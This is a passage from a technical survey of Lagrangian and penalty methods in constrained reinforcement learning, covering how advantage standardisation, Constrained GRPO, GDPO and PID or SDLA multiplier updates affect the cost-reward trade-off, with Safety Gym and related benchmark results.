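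Adam, the usual optimiser for PPO, cancels the divisor's effect only when λ changes slowly. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root of a running average of its square. If every gradient were ten times larger throughout training, the steps would be almost the same. But with the usual settings, the average gradient adapts over about 10 steps and the average square over about 1,000. The divisor therefore prevents a surge in step size when λ jumps. Without it, if a jump in λ made a steady gradient ten times larger, Adam's steps would grow to about 5.2 times their normal size after some 17 updates, and would still be 25 per cent too large after 1,000. With eight gradient steps per batch, the peak would come two or three batches after the jump.

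Dividing the mixed advantage by 1 + λ changes the balance between terms in the loss, and Adam cannot cancel this change even when λ is constant. If the entropy bonus is not divided too, it becomes 1 + λ times larger relative to the advantage term. At λ = 9, a bonus weight of 0.01 acts like a weight of 0.1 would without the division. The same applies to a critic's loss when the critic shares layers with the policy.

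### Scaling the cost by the ratio of gradients

Stooke and colleagues also propose a way to fix the meaning of λ without standardising the advantages. They multiply the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

so the update becomes (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C. At λ = 1, reward and cost now contribute gradients of equal length. In the example, the slopes of return and cost with respect to p are 0.4 and 1, so β = 0.4 and the balance point is λ = 1. If the limit binds at the solution, the two gradients there satisfy ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C, where λ* is the correct raw multiplier. It follows that β = λ*, and the correct scaled multiplier is 1 in any units.

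The scaling was tested on Safety Gym tasks with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without it, multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the controller's settings by 10. On a task where a point robot travels to a goal, the three reward scales produced very different training curves, and with the largest rewards λ had not settled by the end of training. With the scaling, the three curves were nearly identical. The same was true for a four-legged robot.

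Stooke and colleagues also tried a second version of β, which compares the KL divergence produced by a policy update on the reward alone with that produced by an update on the cost alone. It worked, but the curves matched less closely. Both versions estimate a ratio from noisy data, and a cost gradient near zero makes the ratio very large. They smooth β with a moving average that keeps 90 per cent of the previous value, which dampens isolated spikes, but a long period with almost no violations would still raise β.

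### Standardising within groups

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models, has no critic. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt or starting state, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm therefore includes standardisation, applied within each group instead of across the batch.

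If a program sums several rewards before standardising them, the rewards that vary most dominate the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They instead standardise each reward within the group before summing, which makes both correlations 0.71.

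The difference was large in an English-to-Japanese translation task, where one reward measured accuracy and the other readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A language model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in 35.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 68.8 per cent when the rewards were standardised separately. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that rescaling any of the rewards leaves their method's ranking of outputs unchanged.

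*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), brings this question to learned multipliers. It gives the reward a weight λ_R and the cost a weight λ_C that add up to 1, so they equal 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) in the earlier notation. Suppose a program first combines the signals into S = λ_R R − λ_C C. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by σ_S gives

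A = λ_R(R − R̄)/σ_S − λ_C(C − C̄)/σ_S.

Now write Z_R = (R − R̄)/σ_R and Z_C = (C − C̄)/σ_C for the standardised signals:

A = (λ_Rσ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λ_Cσ_C/σ_S) Z_C.

If the reward and cost are combined into S = λ_R R − λ_C C before standardising, the effective weight on the standardised cost is λ_Cσ_C/σ_S instead of λ_C. This weight depends on σ_C, the standard deviation of the cost within the group, and on σ_S, the standard deviation of S, which depends on both λ_R and λ_C. Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and cost separately and then combines them as λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C, so the effective weights are λ_R and λ_C.

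Girgis and colleagues then calculate how the policy gradient responds to a change in a multiplier. Let N_R and N_C be the group averages of R − R̄ and C − C̄, each multiplied by the gradient of the output's log-probability, and let D = λ_R N_R − λ_C N_C. Combining first gives the gradient D/σ_S, whose derivative with respect to λ_C is

−N_C/σ_S + D · Cov(S, C)/σ_S³.

Standardising first gives −N_C/σ_C. The extra term comes from the shared denominator. In the running example it exactly cancels the first term for every λ except 0.4, which also shows why λ acts as a switch there. The full theorem also includes the effect of forcing the weights to sum to 1, which applies under both orders.

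Within one group, the shared denominator σ_S divides every term alike, so the ratio of the cost term to the reward term is the same as in the original Lagrangian. The paper says the denominator changes the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints, which is not true within a group. Distortion arises between groups because each has its own σ_S. The table gives the effective weights for λ_R = 0.1 and λ_C = 0.9, with reward and cost uncorrelated and a standard deviation of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

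| Group | Combine first: reward, cost | Standardise first: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both vary | 0.11, 0.99 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Reward constant | none, 1 | none, 0.9 |
| Cost constant | 1, none | 0.1, none |
| Cost nearly constant (σ_C = 0.001) | 1.00, 0.02 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Combining first gives every group an update of the same size, so when only one signal varies, that signal gets full weight however small its multiplier. In the third row, the program trains on reward at full strength even though the multipliers put 90 per cent of the weight on cost. Combining first is the better choice in the fourth row.

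### One exchange rate per group

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation within groups does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Adding a second starting state to the running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state where fast earns 5 and slow earns 1, with costs of 1 and 0 as before. Choosing fast there adds 4 units of reward, compared with 0.4 in the original state. The table gives the λ at which the two actions score equally under each method, with both actions equally likely in both states.

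| Method | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| No standardisation | 0.4 | 4 |
| Combine, then standardise within groups | 0.4 | 4 |
| Standardise separately over the batch | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Standardise separately within groups | 1 | 1 |

Batch standardisation changes the units of λ but keeps the ratio of 10 between the states, so λ can settle at a value where the policy chooses fast only in the state where it is worth more. Group standardisation removes the difference between the two states. Under a limit of 0.25 on the average cost, the best policy always chooses slow in the first state and chooses fast half the time in the second, for an average return of 1.8. A policy that treats the states alike chooses fast a quarter of the time in both, for an average return of 1.35.

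Combining reward and cost before standardising keeps the correct preference in every group but loses the strength of that preference. Neither order is right for all problems. Standardising reward and cost separately within each group suits tasks where similar exchange rates between them apply to all prompts. Where some prompts justify much more cost than others, the programmer can instead compute σ_R and σ_C over the batch and still centre each group on its own mean.

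### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld and in traffic

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent looks for a goal, avoids lava and keeps its battery charged. Girgis and colleagues limited the rates of lava contact and low battery to 1 per cent each and trained five runs per method for 512,000 episodes, in groups of eight. With separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards their limits, and results varied less between runs. Combining the terms before standardising pushed both rates close to zero early on and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small, but the agent reached the goal less often.

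A sweep of fixed weights showed the same pattern. When the program combined the reward and the lava penalty before standardising, the smallest non-zero lava weight, 0.01, already reduced contact to near its minimum, and larger weights changed little. When it standardised them separately, the weight controlled contact gradually. The second row of the effective-weight table would explain why such a small weight had so large an effect in the first case. Only the goal gives a reward, so in many groups all eight agents probably succeed or all fail. The reward is then constant within the group, and a lava weight of 0.01 acts like a weight of 1.

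The second experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned four-second trajectories. Three constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99 per cent of cases. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene with a serious violation. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic scenes that start from a disturbed position.

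| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Drivable area, Stage 1 | Progress, Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

When standardising came first, the Stage 1 score rose from 0.743 to 0.774, and the gain was larger in Stage 2. PPO-Lagrangian scored even higher in Stage 2 and had the fewest at-fault collisions in both stages, but its cars made less progress. No method met the 99 per cent target for the drivable area on these test scenes. The scores have no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

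The training curves are consistent with the third row of the effective-weight table. When the rewards were combined before standardisation, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to 1, yet compliance stayed below target while progress kept increasing. If all 16 trajectories in a group comply, or all fail, only the progress reward varies, and it gets full weight. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions increased around step 2,500, the collision multiplier rose and the drivable-area multiplier fell.

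Standardising before combining, rather than after, also gave higher scores with fixed weights. It raised the Stage 1 score from 0.445 to 0.490 with equal weights, and from 0.463 to 0.623 with weights based on the supervised model's weaknesses. All four scores were still below the supervised model's.

### Standardising twice

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward within its group, adds the results and then standardises the sum over the whole batch. The paper starts from a loss of information in GRPO, which standardises the total reward. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and two outputs per prompt, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both become (−0.71, 0.71), although the better output satisfies one more requirement in the second case. Standardising the rewards separately gives (−1.41, 1.41) for totals of (0, 2). The loss is complete if three outputs score (1, 1, 0)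 on one requirement and (0, 0, 1) on the other, because all the totals are 1 and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group.

On a task where a language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to call software tools in a fixed format, their method reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for GRPO. The format was correct in 80.7 per cent of its outputs, compared with 76.3 per cent for GRPO. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent, but the model never produced the correct format in any of five runs. Removing the division is therefore not a safe way to avoid these problems.

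The last step stops the advantages from growing as the programmer adds rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it. But it causes a problem when the multiplier is learned. In the running example, the sum after separate standardisation is ±(1 − λ) in every group that contains both actions. Standardising over the batch makes it ±1 again, so the switch reappears at λ = 1. This step also cancels any division by 1 + λ. Liu and colleagues used fixed weights, with which the switch does not cause this problem. *APE* (2026) uses the same two-stage order to combine several rewards when training models that rewrite prompts for image generation.

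Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model went over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, changing the weight had more predictable effects, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent.

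In their third experiment, Girgis and colleagues used constraints to address the same conflict on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers. One constraint required 75, 90 or 95 per cent of answers to be correct, depending on the model's size, and two others covered the format of the output. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

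| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604, 347 | 0.642, 753 | 0.891, 328 |
| GDPO | 0.629, 297 | 0.770, 330 | 0.768, 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 0.640, 247 | 0.751, 335 | 0.731, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardise first | 0.712, 293 | 0.802, 350 | 0.887, 257 |

Standardising before combining gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size, by 5 to 16 percentage points. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than standardising first at 7 billion parameters, with longer answers, but much less accurate at the smaller sizes. GDPO also has no required rate of correct answers, so the comparison with it does not isolate a single difference. Under GDPO, the largest model's answers became shorter but less accurate.

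Girgis and colleagues report that their models met all the required rates on the training problems, but test accuracy fell 4 to 10 points short even with the best method at each size. They set lower rates for smaller models because an unattainable constraint can stall training. The constraint's multiplier keeps rising, and since the weights sum to 1, the weights on the other terms fall.

### When the cost hardly varies

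Separate standardisation can amplify trivial differences in cost, as the last row of the effective-weight table shows. Suppose a group of 16 outputs has costs close to 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Standardising turns these differences into values of about ±1, and the policy learns from them as strongly as from a real collision. Combining before standardising avoids this, because a cost that hardly varies contributes little to the sum.

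Girgis and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using costs that are either 0 or 1. In a group of 16, the standard deviation of such a cost is either zero or at least 0.24. If it is zero, the group gives no information about cost under either order. The program must then set the standardised cost to zero instead of dividing. A zero standard deviation is common near a strict limit. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no violation. The only violation in a group gets a standardised cost of √15, or about 3.9.

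The same happens when every output in a group violates the constraint. The multiplier λ rises, but the cost term stays at zero until some output complies. Raising λ still helps a little under separate standardisation, because it reduces the weight on reward. Larger groups or more random sampling make a compliant output more likely.

Continuous costs need more care. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms inside a learned video model, where a network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. *SafeDojo* standardises reward and cost separately in groups of 16, using the standard deviation plus a small constant ε as each denominator. It then combines them as Â_R − ηÂ_C, where η is the multiplier, without dividing by 1 + η.

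A tiny ε prevents division by zero but does not suppress noise. With a standard deviation of 0.001, an ε of 0.000001 leaves the standardised costs near ±1, whereas an ε of 0.01 reduces them to about ±0.09. A minimum value for σ_C works similarly and leaves groups with normal variation unchanged. Using the standard deviation of the whole batch also solves the problem if outputs in other groups differ in cost. It also restores a common exchange rate.

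On a benchmark of manipulation tasks with obstacles, *SafeDojo* reports that its method completed 53.25 per cent of tasks without a collision, against 45 per cent for the best earlier method. The advantage nearly vanished when the obstacles were in new positions, at 49.62 against 49.50 per cent. The paper does not compare orders of standardisation, but its test of starting values for the multiplier η shows that scale still matters after standardisation. On one task, safe completion was 38 per cent with η starting at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time for η to adjust from a poor starting value.

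## Setting the penalty coefficient during training

A learned multiplier saves the programmer from fixing λ by hand, but the programmer still has to choose where λ starts, which mattered in *SafeDojo*, and how it moves. With the step size η now written K_I, the standard update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)).

Programs that share this line can still move λ at very different speeds.

### Choices inside the standard update

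Benchmarks usually limit an episode's total cost, so the λ update should use the total too. SafePO updates λ this way once per epoch. Comparing the discounted cost with that limit nearly disables the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 and costs spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted cost reaches the limit only when the total reaches 250. A λ that starts at zero would stay there until the total cost was ten times the limit.

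The optimiser also affects how far λ moves at each step. SafePO updates λ with Adam, and the example in its documentation uses a limit of 25, an initial λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. A plain gradient step would add 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875 to λ. Adam divides the violation by its recent size, so its first step is 0.035 whether the agent is over the limit by 25 or by 0.25.

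Taking the maximum with zero is a projection that keeps λ from becoming negative. A program can instead store an unrestricted number ξ and compute λ = log(1 + e^ξ), the softplus function, which is always positive. Another option is to compute the weights on the reward and the cost with a softmax, so that they are positive and sum to 1. With one cost and the reward's softmax input fixed at 0, this amounts to λ = e^ξ. The table shows one update under each rule, using the numbers from SafePO's example.

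| How the program updates λ | λ after one update from 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Plain step, then projection | 0.876 |
| Adam, then projection | 0.036 |
| Softplus or softmax, plain step on ξ | 0.0024 |
| Softplus, gradient taken through the function | 0.0010 |

With both the softplus and softmax forms, λ responds slowly to violations when it is near zero, as it is after a long safe period. When λ is large, the softmax raises it much faster. From λ = 10, the same violation raises λ to about 10.9 with the softplus and to 24 with the softmax.

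Adam's momentum also delays changes of direction. With its usual settings, if the violation has been steady at +5 and then flips to −5, λ keeps rising for six more updates. But Adam is less sensitive to units. If every cost and the limit grow tenfold, the correct λ shrinks tenfold. Plain gradient steps grow tenfold, so λ moves 100 times faster relative to its target. Adam's steps stay the same size, so λ moves only 10 times faster relative to its target.

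Some programs cap λ, as BCPPO does at 50, so that it doesn't grow indefinitely when the agent cannot meet the limit. But a cap below the correct multiplier makes the limit unreachable. With a cap of 0.3 in the running example, the agent would always choose fast.

### Why the cost and λ oscillate

As long as the projection is inactive, λ equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all violations so far. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues attribute the oscillations in Lagrangian training to it.

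The running example shows the mechanism. Suppose the program adjusts p directly, adding 0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian at each iteration, and K_I is also 0.1:

λ ← λ + 0.1(p − 0.25),  then  p ← p + 0.1(0.4 − λ).

Training starts with the correct multiplier and a cost slightly over the limit.

| Iteration | Cost (p) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
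| 47 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 63 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches 0.25. By then it is well above 0.4, and the cost continues downwards. λ therefore runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues show the same 90-degree shift in a real training run with a four-legged robot.

For the general case, they use an equation from Platt and Barr (1988). Let θ be the policy's parameters, f = −J_R and g = J_C − d. In continuous time, the two updates combine into

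θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I g∇g = 0,  with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation describes a spring with friction. The friction term A comes from the curvature of the return and the cost, and if it is positive definite, training converges to a solution that meets the constraint. In the running example, the return and the cost are linear in p, so A is zero and the oscillation never dies out. An entropy bonus adds curvature, which is a reason to keep one besides exploration.

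In the table, λ is updated first, and the policy update then uses the new value, as in Stooke and colleagues' algorithm and OmniSafe's sequence of function calls. If the policy is updated first and λ is then updated using the cost from the same batch, the swings in the example grow by 37 per cent per cycle.

Measurement adds further delay. Stooke and colleagues collected 128 steps from each copy of the environment per iteration, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so an episode that ended in one iteration had begun about eight iterations earlier, under older policies. A single critic that lags behind λ would add to this delay.

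### The PID update, line by line

PID control adds two terms to the integral, one proportional to the current error and one based on its rate of change. In the version by Stooke and colleagues, each iteration runs five lines:

1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← [J_C − J_prev]₊
3. I ← [I + Δ]₊
4. λ ← [K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂]₊
5. J_prev ← J_C

Line 1 computes the violation, which is negative when the agent is within the limit. Line 2 computes how much the cost has risen since the last iteration and ignores falls, so the derivative term resists only increases in cost.

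Line 3 adds the violation to a running sum and stops the sum from going below zero. Without that floor, 100 iterations at a cost of 10 under a limit of 25 would take the sum to −1,500. If the cost then jumped to 50, the sum would need 60 iterations to get back to zero. The printed algorithm has no ceiling on the sum, so a long early violation can leave a large sum that takes equally long to unwind. Capping λ alone does not help, because the sum I keeps growing.

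Line 4 computes λ from scratch. Adding the result to the old λ would give a different controller, in which the proportional term acts as an integral and the integral term becomes a double integral. With K_P = K_D = 0, line 4 reduces to the standard update.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, K_P = K_D = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and the running sum I is 100. If the cost rises from 30 to 35, then Δ = 10, ∂ = 5 and I = 110, so λ = 1 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 2.6. If the cost then drops to 20, λ = −0.5 + 1.05 + 0 = 0.55. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.10 to 1.05.

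Line 5 stores the cost for the next iteration. J_prev starts at zero, so the printed code treats the whole cost of the first batch as a sudden increase. With K_D = 0.1 and an initial cost of 60, that adds 6 to λ for one iteration.

Costs measured on a few episodes are noisy, and the proportional and derivative terms pass that noise straight to λ, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. The proportional signal keeps 95 per cent of its previous value at each iteration. This cuts independent noise to about 16 per cent of its size, but the signal then takes 14 iterations to register half of a sudden change. The derivative signal keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and compares costs 15 iterations apart. Their settings also list a cost scaling of one-tenth, so anyone copying the coefficients should check whether the controller receives the scaled or unscaled cost.

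### Proportional control and the quadratic penalty

A proportional term does the same work as a quadratic penalty. The gradient of the penalised objective J_R − (κ/2)(J_C − d)² is

∇J_R − κ(J_C − d)∇J_C.

A Lagrangian method with λ = K_P(J_C − d) follows this gradient when K_P = κ. Adding an integral term is equivalent to adding a learned multiplier, so PI control (proportional and integral terms without the derivative) matches a quadratic penalty combined with a Lagrangian. The proportional term adds damping, and the integral term removes the steady violation that a quadratic penalty alone leaves.

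In the spring equation, the proportional term changes A to A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ, which can only increase the friction. The running example has no friction without this term. With K_P = 0.25, about 45 per cent of the swing is left after one cycle, and with K_P = 1, about 2 per cent is left. An entropy bonus of weight 0.01 gives roughly as much friction near the limit as K_P = 0.05.

In continuous time with exact gradients, the method of Stooke and colleagues has the same dynamics as the quadratic penalty. They argue that their method avoids a term that the quadratic penalty adds to the friction, κg∇²g, which could be negative. But their λ already includes K_P g, so the term λ∇²g in A contains the same quantity.

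In PPO, PI control fixes λ for the whole policy update, while a quadratic penalty on the predicted cost, such as the one in PPO-EAL with its offset restored, weakens as gradient steps lower that prediction. PI control's proportional term also enters the divisor 1 + λ, so a large violation reduces the weight on reward as well as raising the weight on cost.

### Tests of PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1 over several orders of magnitude of K_I. The four tasks ranged from a point robot with a cost limit of 25 to a 12-jointed, four-legged robot with a limit of 200. For each setting, they averaged four runs and summed the violations over training:

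Σ_k [D_k − d]₊,

where D_k is the average undiscounted episode cost at iteration k. This measure catches violations that an average would hide. In the earlier table the cost averages exactly 0.25, yet each cycle adds about 2 to the sum.

With the standard update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments. Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but large values also lowered the return. With a proportional term, most oscillations fell to the noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I up to 0.1. PI control reduced the summed violations on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. At higher K_I, the fast integral term dominated and K_P made little difference.

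The spring model suggests why a fast multiplier reduces reward. The ratio of λ's swings to the cost's swings grows with the square root of K_I, so raising K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 makes λ move ten times as far for the same movement in cost. Stooke and colleagues used a K_I of 0.1 in the experiment described earlier, where λ swung between its extremes and the agent lost reward. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward at every iteration.

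The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one environment. In two others, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, and derivative control made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit. The slower rise would give an operator more time to intervene.

They set the coefficients by hand and present this as evidence that the method is easy to use. However, *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and the standard update in a trust-region learner, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both methods earned a reward of 2.91. PID control had a lower mean cost during training (13.72 against 16.65), but the cost in its worst 1 per cent of episodes was at least 83, against 64 for the standard update. Neither method converged on a robot-arm task.

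*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control. An observer estimates the unknown influences on the agent's cost, and the controller adjusts λ to compensate for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of its formula, so in principle the new controller does at least as well as either when optimally tuned, but the best settings may be hard to find. The paper reports less oscillation than with the older updates, but so far only in simulation.

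### Structural Dual Adaptation

The updates so far accumulate or filter past costs. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead solves for λ afresh from each batch. For a fixed policy with mean cost c and cost limit d, the Lagrangian dual problem is to minimise λ(d − c) over λ. The solution is λ = 0 if c is below d, and the upper bound λ_max if c is above d. The standard update avoids jumping between these two values only because it takes small steps.

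Adding a term λ²/(2β) makes the answer continuous. The minimiser becomes β[c − d]₊, capped at λ_max, which is proportional control again with K_P = β. It stays at zero until the agent has broken the limit. To let λ react earlier, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) minimises

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the discounted reward and cost of a whole trajectory, E averages over the batch and τ is a temperature. When the solution lies between 0 and λ_max, setting the derivative to zero gives

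λ = β(c + m(λ) − d).

Here m(λ) is an average of the trajectories' costs, weighted towards trajectories with a high penalised return R − λC. If all trajectories cost the same, m equals c, and λ becomes positive once the cost passes half the limit. The program finds λ by ternary search, which discards a third of the interval each round and needs no learning rate for λ. Fifteen rounds narrow an interval of length 10 to about 0.02.

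The method still requires choosing β, which determines the value at which the cost settles. In the running example, fast and slow have equal penalised returns at λ = 0.4, so m = p and the equation gives p = (0.25 + 0.4/β)/2.

| β | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | always fast |
| 0.8 | p = 0.375 |
| 1.6 | p = 0.25 |
| 3.2 | p = 0.19 |

Only β = 1.6 puts the agent at the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the constrained optimum when β equals the correct multiplier divided by m, which here is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. Using that formula requires knowing the correct multiplier in advance. Their default of β = 0.1 fails in the example because λ can never exceed 0.175, which is below the required 0.4. The default suits larger costs better, since it gives λ = 2.5 when c, m and d all equal 25.

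Their convergence theorem covers small tabular problems with an entropy bonus. It requires β to be below a bound that contains the exponential of λ_max times the largest possible cost, divided by τ. With λ_max = 10, τ = 1 and a discounted cost of up to 100, no usable β would satisfy this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can still converge, but the theorem does not explain why it does with neural networks.

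The experiments are more encouraging. Yu and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian throughout training on two robots, with a cost limit of 25.

| Robot and method | Updates over the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
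| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

SDLA changes λ about ten times as much per update, so it does not work by keeping λ stable. Large changes in λ are harmless if they track the current cost closely enough. The final rewards on Ant were nearly equal, at 3,200 and 3,206.

Some of the improvement comes from reacting before the cost reaches the limit. To separate this effect, Yu and colleagues tested a version that starts the penalty at a fixed half of the limit. It broke the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant and 74.1 per cent on Swimmer, compared with 6.7 and 27.1 per cent for the full method, so the adaptive signal does more than start the penalty earlier. When β was varied from 0.1 to infinity on Ant, the final cost stayed below 25 and the reward fell by at most 4 per cent, so the exact value matters less there than in the running example.

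On HASARD, a benchmark where agents act on camera images, SDLA kept its mean cost within the limit in all 18 settings. The PID version of PPO did so in nine and exceeded the limit by at most 5 per cent in the rest. PID control holds the cost close to the limit, while SDLA's cost often settles well below it.

SDLA also earned more reward in most settings, but the multiplier rule may not be the only reason. In one setting it earned 19.46, compared with 8.99 for PID control and 9.68 for PPO with no constraint. A better λ cannot easily explain a reward twice that of unconstrained PPO. The baseline results came from archived runs, so other differences in training could have contributed.

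### Fixed and learned multipliers compared

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed λ works as well as a learned one. They used four navigation tasks and four in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value. They then picked the value at which the average cost crossed the limit and compared it with learning λ through the standard update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. The study took 2,480 training runs.

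The return and cost curves differed greatly between tasks, even though the program scaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Results also varied widely between seeds. The best λ also changed with the cost limit. On a task where a point robot circles an area, lowering the limit below about 20 greatly reduced return, while raising it above that increased return only slightly. The correct λ is the slope of return against cost, so a value that suits one part of the curve is wrong for another.

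According to the running example, a fixed λ near its threshold will produce very different policies in different runs. This happened with the speed-limited robots at a cost limit of 400. The table gives the average costs and standard deviations over the ten seeds.

| Robot | Fixed λ | Standard update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
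| HalfCheetah | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
| Ant | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

On HalfCheetah, the spread with a fixed λ is larger than the average, so some runs must have far exceeded the cost limit while others incurred very little cost. Both learned updates reduced the spread on every robot. The study's best evidence for learning λ is this reduction, along with the 250 runs per task it took to find the fixed values.

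Neither learned update was consistently better. Spoor and colleagues found that, across 16 combinations of task and limit, the standard update gave the highest return within the limit in seven, PID control in six and the fixed λ in two. No method met the limit in the remaining combination. The standard update met the limit in 12 combinations, while PID control and the fixed λ each met it in nine.

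These counts should not settle the case against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, this setting finished at a cost of 27.5. At that level of violation, the integral term raises λ by only 0.00175 per iteration, so an increase of 1 would take about 570 iterations, a third of the training run. The standard update used a learning rate of 0.035, which moves λ roughly 20 times faster with Adam and 350 times faster with plain steps. The proportional term also adds only 0.00175, too little to have a damping effect, so the study in effect tested a very slow integral controller.

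The comparison shows how much a learned multiplier depends on its settings. According to OmniSafe's guide, a high initial λ or learning rate can reduce reward, and a low one can leave violations. Even a well-chosen setting controls only an average. Results varied widely across the ten seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

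Learning λ can still require the search over fixed weights that it is supposed to avoid, as in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its agents update λ between episodes at deployment, not during on-policy training, but the update needs the same choices. The paper uses one number, λ_max, as both the step size and the upper bound. To find it, the researchers ran each environment with eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and took the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level. The result was 1 in a small grid world, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others.

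## What comparative benchmarks show

Most published evidence on penalised objectives comes from studies that run several whole algorithms on the same tasks and compare their final return and cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) established this format in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym. They used 18 environments (three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty), three random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

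Scores are relative to PPO with no constraint, which counts as 1.0. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.24 and a violation (cost above the limit) of 0.026, so it removed about 97 per cent of the excess cost but lost about three-quarters of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had a return of 0.784 and a violation of 0.593. It kept most of the return but left more than half of the excess cost, although it is designed to stay close to the limit at every iteration.

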